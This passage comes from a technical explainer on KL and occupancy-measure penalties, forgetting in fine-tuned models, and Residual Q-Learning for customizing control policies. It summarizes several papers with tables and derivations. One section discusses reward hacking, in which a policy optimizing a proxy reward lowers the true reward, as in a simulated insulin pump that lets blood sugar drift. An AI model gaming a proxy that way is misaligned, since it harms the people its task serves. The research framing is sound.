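Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the consequences by training two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. They tried k1 and k3 in both positions:

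| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the loss | That of the opposite KL direction | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The formulas above may explain why k3 did so badly in the reward. For a single decision, its gradient is that of KL(new ‖ reference) *minus* KL(reference ‖ new). Near the reference, the two terms' gradients nearly cancel, so the penalty does little to keep the policy close. Further away, the second term rewards the policy for dropping actions that the reference used.

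Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6 percent higher in relative terms than with the other choice on mathematics, and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training did not cover. Llama's scores were 16 percent higher on mathematics but only 4 percent higher on the sciences. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but the results do not show that it mainly protects abilities outside the training task.

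Shah and colleagues did not test k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares all three estimators on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it token by token. Learning was stable and effective only with k2. With k1, the estimated divergence fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control.

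### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

All of these measures compare choices in a given state without directly comparing where the agent ends up. Suppose a car that leaves the road gets stuck for the rest of a 900-decision lap. At each decision, the reference policy leaves the road with probability 0.0001 and the new policy with probability 0.01. Once off the road, the two behave identically.

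The divergence on the road is 0.036 nats per decision. Averaged over the whole lap it is only 0.004, because the new car soon leaves the road and the policies agree from then on. But the reference spends 96 percent of the lap on the road, and the new policy only 11 percent. (The total divergence over the lap is 3.6 nats, so the change is much easier to see in a sum than in an average.)

An occupancy measure describes this difference directly. It is the distribution of states and actions that a policy produces over time, with later steps discounted:

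μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π Σ_t γ^t 1{ s_t = s, a_t = a }

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a* at time *t*, and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to one. A policy's average reward, with the same discounting, is Σ μ_π(s, a) r(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward under any reward function. Matching occupancy measures is therefore more closely tied to performance than having similar action probabilities.

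Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for using occupancy distances to protect against reward hacking. They call what people really want the true reward and a flawed measure of it the proxy reward. A user's add-on reward is often a proxy too. The paper defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's.

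A simulated insulin pump is one example of how action distance can mislead. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the new policy gives slightly less at each decision than the reference policy does. Each dose is similar to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

If the correlation between proxy and true reward is *r*, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

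(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ (proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) χ²(μ_π̂ ‖ μ_π) ) ]

The gains are improvements over the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. The proof relies on an inequality: when the distribution of states and actions shifts from μ_π to μ_π̂, the average of any quantity changes by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under μ_π. Laidlaw and colleagues apply this to the standardized proxy minus *r* times the standardized true reward, a difference with variance 1 − r².

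When r = 0.8 and the proxy reward improves by one standard deviation, the true reward must improve by at least half a standard deviation if χ² = 1. At χ² = 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25 standard deviations, so the user can't tell from it whether the change helped.

The same inequality applies to fidelity. The basic reward can fall by at most its standard deviation times √χ², even if that reward is unknown. The bound is useless if the new policy goes somewhere the reference never went, because χ² is then infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound can never rise above zero. However, they prove that no guarantee of this general kind is possible for a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, because some environment exists in which the penalized score improves and the true reward falls.

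Occupancy distance is harder to measure because it can't be computed exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Its output estimates the log-ratio of their occupancies. They retrain the discriminator as the policy changes and subtract a penalty based on its output from the proxy reward.

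They tried this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. A fifth test used a language model, where the occupancy and action distances are the same because the whole answer counts as a single action. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty weight. Higher is better.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Grid world | Language model |
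|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, unchanged | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

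The most striking results are for insulin, where penalties on actions prevented disaster but gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalties on occupancy removed about a third of the shortfall. In traffic control, by contrast, most of the benefit came from having any penalty at all. Penalties on state occupancy that ignored actions gave the best result on the pandemic (−10.24 with KL), but the chi-squared version reached only −2.18 on traffic, worse than either action penalty.

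Chi-squared usually matched or beat KL, and Laidlaw and colleagues found it less sensitive to the choice of weight. The comparison overstates how well every method would perform in practice, because choosing the best weight requires the true reward, which a real user would not have.

### Which distances predict forgetting?

A distance's usefulness for measuring fidelity depends on how well it predicts the loss of old abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor*. They first compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

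The researchers trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. For each method, they trained many models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs.

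Reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task and left old scores nearly unchanged, even though the reward was only success or failure and the objective had no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new scores but substantially lowered the old ones. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task.

To find out what drives forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a problem small enough to run hundreds of times. They first trained a small network on two tasks together, recognizing items of clothing and labeling a handwritten digit with *any* digit of the same parity, so that 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct labels for a 4. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much its clothing recognition got worse. Many policies solve the parity task perfectly, so the network can succeed by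 changing its original policy a little or a lot.

For each distance, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. They measured the distances between outputs on the *new* task, so they didn't need any images of clothing.

| Distance | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(reference ‖ new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new ‖ reference) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
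| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, scaled by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |

The two KL directions perform similarly, and both do much better than every other measure. With the language models, KL(reference ‖ new) gave an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute partly to noise in estimating both divergence and accuracy.

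They also tested whether the distance itself affected forgetting or was only correlated with a better training algorithm. For the parity task, they could calculate the correct labels that kept the network closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused *less* forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. So forgetting depended on the target policy, and the algorithm mattered mainly because it influenced that target.

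The driving example shows why learning from one's own attempts tends to keep a policy close to the original. Suppose the inside and grass lines count as correct, but the middle line does not. A policy that learns only from its own successful attempts ends up choosing the inside line with probability of about 0.98, the grass line with 0.02, and the middle line with 0. Its KL(new ‖ reference) is 0.67 nats, the lowest possible for a fully correct policy. Learning from a teacher who always demonstrates the grass line also produces a fully correct policy, but its divergence is 4.6 nats.

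Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for success-or-failure rewards, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. Their theorem concerns KL(new ‖ reference), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference ‖ new). On the chemistry task, they found that the important factor was learning from the model's own answers, and that learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference.

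Later work supports the comparison between training methods more strongly than the claim that KL divergence determines forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller divergences and less forgetting with reinforcement learning. But the correlation between KL(reference ‖ new) and forgetting was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain about 27 percent of the variation. Among supervised methods, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Each estimate used only 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weak relationship.

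*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a clearer counterexample. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability than the supervised one, despite a larger KL divergence in its outputs. It also preserved more of the internal components that had performed the old task. This reversed ranking is harder to attribute to noise than an imperfect correlation would be, although it comes from a single setting.

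Supervised training does not always do worse than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both learned from demonstrations by a larger Qwen model. Gemma's forgetting was much broader, and the supervised Qwen model beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside the training task. This fits the idea that forgetting depends on how far the training data are from what the model would already have done, but it does not show that KL is the right measure of that distance.

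KL on the new task is therefore a reasonable warning sign for someone who lacks the old data, but it is too unreliable to replace a test of the old abilities when one is available.

### Measuring outcomes, and measuring weights

Basic-task reward, success rate, lap time and benchmark scores show directly whether an agent still does its job. They also express any loss in performance in units people can judge, such as seconds per lap.

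Measuring outcomes reliably takes many trials. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their robot on 100 random object positions, and a success rate from 100 trials has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Rare failures require even more trials. If a modified car crashes once in a thousand laps, a test of 100 laps has about a 10 percent chance of including a crash. A probability-based measure can reveal such a change earlier, because it shows that a bad action has become more likely before the agent takes it.

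Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a model can also lose benchmark points because its answers no longer have the expected format, even though the ability being tested is intact. To check for this, they compared how the models internally represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs as in the original model, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised model 0.56, so the supervised model had changed in more than the format of its answers.

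Distance between weights is the easiest measure to compute because it requires no data or test runs, but it is hard to interpret. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes many weights but no outputs, and a small change to a few sensitive weights can greatly alter behavior. Even scaling each weight by its importance to the old task, which requires old-task data, gave an R² of only 0.58 in the parity experiment.

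The number of weights changed is also a poor measure. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it alters only a small part of the network. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed these sparse changes to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away small updates. At higher precision, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer sparse.

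| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(new ‖ reference) | Frequent use of actions the reference rarely took | Abandoned actions; how much an action matters | Both policies' probabilities; samples from the new policy |
| KL(reference ‖ new) | Abandoned actions and lost variety | New actions that the reference rarely took | Both policies' probabilities; samples from the reference |
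| Total variation | The overall amount of probability that moved | Rare but dangerous new actions | Both policies' probabilities |
| Chi-squared on actions | New or formerly rare actions, with heavy emphasis | Abandoned actions; a few rare samples can dominate the estimate | Both policies' probabilities; many samples |
| Occupancy distance | Changes in where the agent ends up | Which decision caused the change; the order of events | Runs of both policies; usually a trained discriminator |
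| Task reward, success rate, lap time, benchmarks | Loss of performance on the tasks tested | Untested abilities, style and rare failures | The old task, a way to score it and enough trials |
| Distance between weights | That the network has changed | Whether its behavior has changed | Both sets of weights |

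## How can a policy stand in for a reward and value function that nobody has?

The goal of policy customization is to find the best policy under the reward ω r + r_R, but the person modifying the policy often knows only the add-on reward r_R. Residual Q-Learning, which Li and colleagues proposed along with the problem, uses the reference policy's action probabilities in place of the basic reward r and its Q-function. If the reference policy is a maximum-entropy policy, these probabilities contain everything about the basic task that the solution requires.

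### What the probabilities reveal

Taking the logarithm of the closed form for a maximum-entropy policy gives

α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So an action's log-probability, times the entropy weight α, equals its soft Q-value minus a term that depends only on the state. Log-probabilities can therefore be used to compare actions in the same state, but not to tell whether the state itself is good. For example, a driving policy can split evenly between left and right both when the car is on an open straight and when it will hit a wall whatever it does.

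This looks like a serious gap, since an agent that plans ahead has to compare states. It turns out to be harmless because of the soft Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of the state that follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states *s′*. If turning left leads toward the wall, the Q-value of turning left is already low, so the reference policy rarely turns left. The probabilities of the actions that lead to a bad state therefore reflect that the state is bad.

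### The derivation

The combined task has a soft Bellman equation of its own, with a new Q-function Q̂, a new value function V̂ and an entropy weight α̂ that the modifier chooses:

Q̂(s, a) = ω r(s, a) + r_R(s, a) + γ E[ V̂(s′) ]

V̂(s) = α̂ log Σ_a exp( Q̂(s, a) / α̂ )

Nobody can solve this directly without r. Li and colleagues instead look for the residual Q-function, which is the combined task's Q-function minus the weighted Q-function of the basic task:

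Q_R(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − ω Q(s, a)

Subtracting ω times the basic task's Bellman equation from the combined task's gives

Q_R(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + γ E[ V̂(s′) − ω V(s′) ]

The unknown reward has gone, because ω r appeared in both equations. The unknown value V(s′) is still there, and V̂(s′) depends on Q̂, which is unknown too. But Q̂ equals Q_R + ωQ, and Q equals α log π + V, so

V̂(s′) = α̂ log Σ_a′ exp( [ Q_R(s′, a′) + ωα log π(a′ | s′) + ω V(s′) ] / α̂ )

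The term ωV(s′) is the same for every action *a′*. It therefore comes out of the sum as a common factor, and after the logarithm and the multiplication by α̂ it is simply ωV(s′) again:

V̂(s′) = ω V(s′) + α̂ log Σ_a′ exp( [ Q_R(s′, a′) + ωα log π(a′ | s′) ] / α̂ )

Putting this into the equation for Q_R cancels ωV(s′), the last unknown. With ω′ written for the product ωα, the result is

Q_R(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + γ E[ α̂ log Σ_a′ exp( [ Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′ | s′) ] / α̂ ) ]

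The customized policy follows from Q̂ in the same way, since V(s) again drops out when the probabilities are made to sum to one:

π̂(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(ω′/α̂) exp( Q_R(s, a) / α̂ )

This is the solution for a single decision with the residual Q-value in place of the immediate add-on reward. (Anyone who checks the longer derivation in the appendix to Li and colleagues' paper will find a reversed sign where it solves the Bellman equation for r. The main text has it right.)

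Removing the new requirement is a quick test of the formula. If r_R is zero everywhere and ω′ equals α̂, Q_R = 0 solves the equation, because the reference policy's probabilities sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero. The customized policy is then the reference policy.

To find Q_R, one starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the equation with the current estimate on the right-hand side. In large problems, a neural network represents the estimate. The agent acts in the environment and records each state, action, add-on reward and next state. Training then moves the network's output toward the right-hand side of the equation, calculated with a slowly updated copy of the network. Each training step also requires the reference policy's log-probabilities in the next state.

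With continuous actions the sum over all actions is impractical. Li and colleagues train a second network to represent the customized policy and replace the logarithm of the sum with an average over that policy's actions:

E_π̂[ Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′ | s′) − α̂ log π̂(a′ | s′) ]

### The exchange rate that the weight conceals

The entropy weight α used to train the reference policy may also be unknown. It appears in the final formulas only multiplied by ω, so the modifier can choose their product, the fidelity weight ω′, without knowing either factor. This makes the method usable, but the modifier no longer knows how much a unit of the old reward counts against a unit of the new one.

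For example, suppose the basic reward is −1 per second of lap time and the user would accept a lap two seconds slower to avoid one trip onto the grass. With an add-on penalty of 2 per trip, the right ω is 1. If the reference policy's entropy weight was 0.1, the user needs ω′ = 0.1. If the entropy weight was 0.01, the same ω′ makes ω equal to 10, and the agent will give up only a fifth of a second to avoid each trip.

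Observing the reference policy can't settle which case it is, because the action probabilities don't determine the scale of the reward. Multiplying the basic reward and the entropy weight α by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. Someone who knew the true difference in soft Q-value between two actions in one state could calculate α by dividing that difference by the difference in the actions' log-probabilities. Without such outside information, the user has to use trial and error.

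Li and colleagues knew α for the reference policies they had trained by reinforcement learning, and set ω′ equal to α, which made ω equal to 1. The value of ω′ was 1 for balancing a pole and for highway driving, 0.1 for driving a car up a hill and 0.0097 for parking. The same exchange rate required fidelity weights that differed by a factor of about a hundred, so a value of ω′ that suits one agent is a poor guide for another.

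### The log-probability as a reward

Adding ω′ log π(a | s) to both sides of the update, and writing Q_aug for Q_R + ω′ log π, gives

Q_aug(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + ω′ log π(a | s) + γ E[ α̂ log Σ_a′ exp( Q_aug(s′, a′) / α̂ ) ]

This is an ordinary soft Bellman equation for the reward r_R + ω′ log π. So in principle, any maximum-entropy algorithm can customize a policy if it receives the reference policy's log-probability as an extra reward at every step.

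It may seem odd that a log-probability can replace a reward. Combining the first two equations of this section shows why it can:

α log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] − V(s)

The scaled log-probability, α log π, is the basic reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. Over an episode, the value added at one step is subtracted at the next, after discounting, so of the value terms, only those for the starting and final states remain. If the final value is zero, an agent that collects α log π as its reward receives, on average, the basic return minus the value of the starting state. The agent can't influence that value, so the same policies maximize both returns.

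Adding differences of this kind to a reward is an established technique called reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) derives a general version for maximum-entropy problems. It uses an exact relation between the optimal soft value functions of two tasks, whose rewards and dynamics may differ. Exact relations between old and new solutions were therefore known before Residual Q-Learning, whose practical advantage is that it needs only the policy from the old task.

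The shaped reward is also more informative at each step than the basic reward. When the car turns toward a wall, the basic reward may be zero until the car hits it, but the log-probability drops as soon as the car turns. This is how the short-range planner described earlier could do better with log-probabilities than with the basic reward.

The two forms have the same best policy, but they aren't equally easy to learn. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a standard algorithm given the log-probability as a reward failed to learn a parking task that the residual version learned. They attribute this to the complexity of log π. A network that estimates Q_aug has to reproduce log π, while a network that estimates Q_R can learn only the correction because the reference policy already provides log π.

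Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the returns of its sampled actions, can use the reward form more naturally. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang and colleagues add two terms to the reward at every step:

r_R(s, a) + ω′ log π(a | s) − α̂ log π̂(a | s)

They use this reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. The last term, the entropy bonus, must count toward the return from all earlier actions. Many PPO implementations add only the entropy of the current decision, which doesn't reward the agent for reaching states where it will have several good options.

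### What a KL penalty optimizes

When ω′ and α̂ have the same value β, the reward above becomes r_R − β log(π̂/π), the add-on reward with the usual KL penalty. This is the basis for Wang and colleagues' result that a KL penalty can optimize the plain sum r + r_R, together with an entropy bonus of weight β. They state four conditions:

- The reference policy is a maximum-entropy policy for r, so its log-probabilities differ in proportion to its soft Q-values.
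- It is optimal for r, including in states that it rarely visits but the new policy may visit often.
- The entropy weight behind it, α, equals β.
- The sum that the user wants has ω = 1.

The derivation also requires both tasks to have the same environment and discount factor, with one entropy weight α for all states. The penalty must count toward the return at every future step, and training must find the best policy.

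If the conditions on α and ω aren't met, the agent still optimizes the old reward, but with a different weight relative to the new one. With a KL weight of β, it maximizes (β/α) r + r_R whatever α was.

Any policy that gives every action some probability is the optimal maximum-entropy policy for at least one reward, namely α log π. With that reward, the soft value of every state is zero, and the closed form returns π. A KL penalty toward such a policy can therefore always be read as adding a hidden reward. The conditions on the reference policy only determine whether that reward is the one that the agent's designers or demonstrators cared about. For example, if an imitation policy has copied a driver's wobble, the hidden reward includes a reward for wobbling.

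Wang and colleagues extend their interpretation to language models. If human language follows the exponential form for some implicit reward, and a model trained on text is close to optimal for that reward, then fine-tuning with a KL penalty maximizes the sum of the implicit reward and the reward learned from people's preferences. By the argument above, such an implicit reward always exists, but it is higher for likelier text. A common misconception written fluently can score higher than a true statement that people rarely write, so this interpretation alone is no reason to think the penalty preserves accuracy.

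Some evidence suggests that real reference policies violate the conditions. Wang and colleagues trained three simulated robots with entropy weights of about 0.13, 0.0001 and 0.001, and used the same values as β in their comparison with a KL penalty. In the version with separate weights, they chose ω′ values of 0.17, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing these by the entropy weights gives an ω of about 1.3 for the running robot, 100 for the four-legged one and 10 for the hopping one. The experiment judged every policy on the plain sum r + r_R, so ω = 1 should have been best if the theory had applied exactly. But the separate weights gave higher average totals on all three robots, though only slightly higher on the running one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reference policies, but imperfect training of the new policies could also have contributed.

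### Why two solutions cannot simply be added

One shortcut is to solve the add-on task alone and add its Q-function to the weighted log-probability of the reference policy. Li and colleagues show that a familiar fine-tuning method does essentially this. It penalizes divergence from the reference policy when choosing the current action, but learns its Q-function from the add-on reward without subtracting the penalties for later actions. They call the result a greedy approximation, and a small example shows how it fails.

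An agent first goes left or right, and the reference policy does each half the time. Neither move earns any add-on reward. On the left, one action earns an add-on reward of 5 and the other earns 0, but the reference policy takes the first with probability 0.01. On the right, both actions earn 2. The fidelity and entropy weights are both 1, and there is no discounting.

Residual Q-Learning works backward from the second choice:

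Q_R(left) = log( 0.01 e⁵ + 0.99 e⁰ ) ≈ 0.91

Q_R(right) = log( e² ) = 2

The reference probabilities on the right don't matter, because both actions there earn the same and the probabilities sum to one. Since the reference policy gives left and right equal probability at the first choice, the odds of going right are exp(2 − 0.91), or about 3 to 1, so the agent goes right about 75 percent of the time.

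Solving the add-on task alone gives very different values, because nothing in that task discourages the rare action:

Q_add-on(left) = log( e⁵ + e⁰ ) ≈ 5.01

Q_add-on(right) = log( e² + e² ) ≈ 2.69

An agent that adds these values to the reference log-probabilities goes left about 91 percent of the time. But the reference log-probabilities also apply to its second choice, so after going left it takes the rewarding action only 60 percent of the time. The average add-on reward on the left is therefore 3 instead of 5.

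| | Chance of going left | Average add-on reward | KL divergence from the reference (nats) | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Residual Q-Learning | 25% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Simple addition | 91% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Simple addition does worse than leaving the agent alone on the objective that both methods are meant to maximize. It earns more add-on reward than Residual Q-Learning does with both weights set to 1. But lowering those weights to 0.7 gives Residual Q-Learning an average add-on reward of 3.2 at a divergence of 1.8 nats, which is more add-on reward and less divergence than simple addition produces.

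The loss that simple addition leaves out can be interpreted in terms of the hidden reward. If the reference policy is a maximum-entropy policy with α = 1 and takes one action 99 times as often as another at the last step, the rarer action earns 4.6 units less of basic reward (ln 99). Choosing it to get the add-on reward of 5 therefore gives a net gain of only 0.4.

The example also shows how much can depend on small probabilities. The residual value of going left would be 0.14 if the reference policy gave the rewarding action a probability of 0.001, and 1.69 if the probability were 0.03. An imitation policy has seen few examples of its rarest actions, so its estimates of their probabilities are likely to be poor. A new requirement that calls for such actions relies on those estimates.

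### Earlier work on combining policies

Researchers had been trying to build new policies out of old ones well before anyone framed the problem as customization. Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) gives an exact rule for the linearly solvable problems described earlier, in which the controller pays a KL cost for changing a system's natural behavior. The tasks must share their dynamics and their running costs, and differ only in the cost of the state in which they end. Two such tasks with final costs f₁ and f₂ combine into a task with the final cost

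f = −log( ½ exp(−f₁) + ½ exp(−f₂) )

The best controller for the new task is a mixture of the two old controllers. Each old controller's share is proportional to exp(−v), where v is its expected future cost from the current state. If the costs are 1.2 and 2.3, the shares are 75 and 25 percent. The rule is exact because the Bellman equation for these problems is linear in exp(−v), so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution.

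The combined cost f is low wherever *either* f₁ or f₂ is low. When Todorov combined controllers that move a simulated arm to two different targets, the arm went to one or the other, and could switch if something pushed it on the way. Policy customization instead needs a combination that makes the agent do the old task and meet the new requirement at once.

In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) tried to satisfy both tasks by averaging the tasks' soft Q-functions. They prove that this average is never lower than the true Q-function of the averaged reward, and exceeds it by at most an amount that depends on how much the two policies disagree in future states. If the policies always pick different actions, their divergence is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the error. Maximum-entropy policies usually overlap and combine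 better.

Their experiments used tasks that could be done together. One simulated policy pushed a cylinder to a line on a table, and another pushed it to a line perpendicular to the first. The combined policy pushed the cylinder to the intersection with an average error of 0.11, the same as that of a policy trained to reach that point. A real robot arm had one policy for stacking Lego blocks and another for avoiding an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time and completed the stack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the combined policy avoided it and succeeded in all 10.

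Averaging fails when the two policies head for the same area to get incompatible rewards. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) constructs such cases. In a small grid world, two tasks each offer a reward of 1 in the same corner, but in different squares, so no single square earns both. The opposite corner offers 0.75 for both tasks in the same squares. Each policy alone heads for the first corner, and so does their combination, even though the best average reward there is 0.5, compared with 0.75 in the opposite corner.

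Their remedy is to subtract a correction, C, for future disagreement between the policies. The formula in the paper is for weighted averages of rewards. For a plain sum with an entropy weight of 1, it becomes

C(s, a) = −γ E[ log Σ_a′ π₁(a′ | s′) π₂(a′ | s′) exp( −C(s′, a′) ) ]

In the two-step example, the policy that solves the add-on task alone takes the rewarding action on the left 99.3 percent of the time, and the reference policy takes it 1 percent of the time. The products of the two policies' probabilities for each action sum to 0.0166, so the correction is 4.10. Subtracting that from 5.01 leaves a residual value of 0.91. On the right, the correction is 0.69, which leaves 2. It removes the duplicate of an entropy bonus that simple addition counts once in each task.

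Divergence correction and Residual Q-Learning therefore arrive at the same policy when each is solved exactly. Hunt and colleagues train a network to estimate the correction for every weighting of the two tasks, so a user can change the weighting later without further training. On a simulated four-legged robot, the corrected policy almost always reached the area that served both tasks, unlike the uncorrected one. But they warn that the correction becomes much harder to estimate with more than two tasks.

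Divergence correction also has a drawback for policy customization, because it requires first solving the add-on task by itself. If that task is to keep a racing car off the grass, the solution can be to stand still, and a policy trained that way may never learn anything about the grass at racing speed. Residual Q-Learning learns the residual values while the reference policy influences the agent's actions, so it collects experience from a car that is still racing.

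## What happened when control agents were retrained this way?

Residual Q-Learning changes how a training algorithm updates its value estimates, so engineers can build it into existing maximum-entropy algorithms. Li and colleagues built it into soft Q-learning, for agents that pick from a list of actions, and into soft actor-critic (SAC), for agents whose actions are continuous, such as steering angles. In 2025, Wang and colleagues added a PPO version.

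| Algorithm | What it stores | What it trains | What it needs from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual soft Q-learning | Past steps: state, action, add-on reward, next state | A network for the residual Q-function | The probability of every available action |
| Residual SAC | The same | Two residual Q-networks and a policy network | The log-probability of actions the new policy proposes, and its slope |
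| Residual PPO | Only the latest batch of episodes | A policy network and a value network | The log-probability of each action taken |

SAC requires the most access to the reference policy because it improves the new policy by following the gradient of log π with respect to the action. It therefore needs the reference network itself or something that supplies its derivatives. The other two need only an interface that returns probabilities.

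None of the three uses the basic reward, but they don't save much training. Li and colleagues used the same training settings for customization as for the original reinforcement learning, which meant 800,000 steps for their hardest task.

### Four small tasks

Li and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, each with a new requirement:

- **CartPole:** balance a pole on a moving cart, and now also keep the cart near the center of its track.
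- **Mountain Car:** drive an underpowered car up a hill with little energy, and now also avoid pushing away from the goal.
- **Highway:** drive quickly through three lanes of traffic without a collision, and now also keep to the rightmost lane.
- **Parking:** stop in a given slot, and now also avoid touching the slot boundaries.

The experiments used two reference policies for each task. The first was trained by reinforcement learning on the basic reward. The second was trained with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which the agent learns to behave so that a classifier cannot tell its behavior from the demonstrations. The demonstrations came from the first policy rather than from people, so these experiments don't test whether customization preserves a human style.

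| Task and measure | Reference policy from | New requirement, before → after | Success, before → after | Requirement after training on the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: distance from center | Reinforcement learning | 0.15 → 0.05 | 100% → 100% | 0.05 |
| | Imitation | 0.19 → 0.07 | 100% → 100% | |
| Mountain Car: pushes away from the goal | Reinforcement learning | 42.3 → 37.9 | 100% → 100% | 27.9 |
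| | Imitation | 64.4 → 41.1 | 100% → 100% | |
| Highway: lane position (0 is left, 1 is right) | Reinforcement learning | 0.46 → 0.97 | 97.2% → 97.2% | 0.97 |
| | Imitation | 0.50 → 0.99 | 96.0% → 93.0% | |

In CartPole, and in Highway with the first reference policy, customization did about as well as training on the full reward. In Mountain Car it removed only four pushes per episode, while training on the full reward removed fourteen and lost less than one percent of the basic reward.

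Li and colleagues say that the customized policies keep the same level of performance on the basic tasks. That's mostly right, but the imitation policy in Highway failed more often, with its failure (collision) rate rising from 4 to 7 percent. Its average basic reward rose slightly, from 40.0 to 40.4, so the extra collisions can't be seen from the reward alone.

Parking was the hardest task and showed the largest gains. The table also includes simple addition, a shortcut that solves the add-on task by itself and adds the result to the reference policy's log-probabilities.

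| Parking policy | Parked successfully | Touched no boundary | Basic reward | Add-on reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference from reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 57.6% | −7.08 | −1.55 | −8.63 |
| Customized by residual SAC | 98.7% | 96.1% | −7.60 | −0.03 | −7.63 |
| Customized by simple addition | 84.1% | 70.4% | −7.38 | −0.26 | −7.64 |
| Reference from imitation | 70.9% | 11.3% | −12.37 | −4.94 | −17.31 |
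| Customized by residual SAC | 83.6% | 66.1% | −7.93 | −0.32 | −8.25 |
| Customized by simple addition | 69.1% | 48.8% | −7.63 | −0.49 | −8.12 |
| Trained on the full reward | 99.3% | 74.2% | −6.81 | −0.38 | −7.19 |

With the stronger reference policy, residual SAC nearly eliminated boundary violations, while its success rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. It touched fewer boundaries than the policy trained on the full reward, but that policy had a higher total reward because it earned more on the basic task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation errors in the networks. The customized policy still parks the car almost as reliably as before, but it takes a completely different path into the slot, as they note on their project page.

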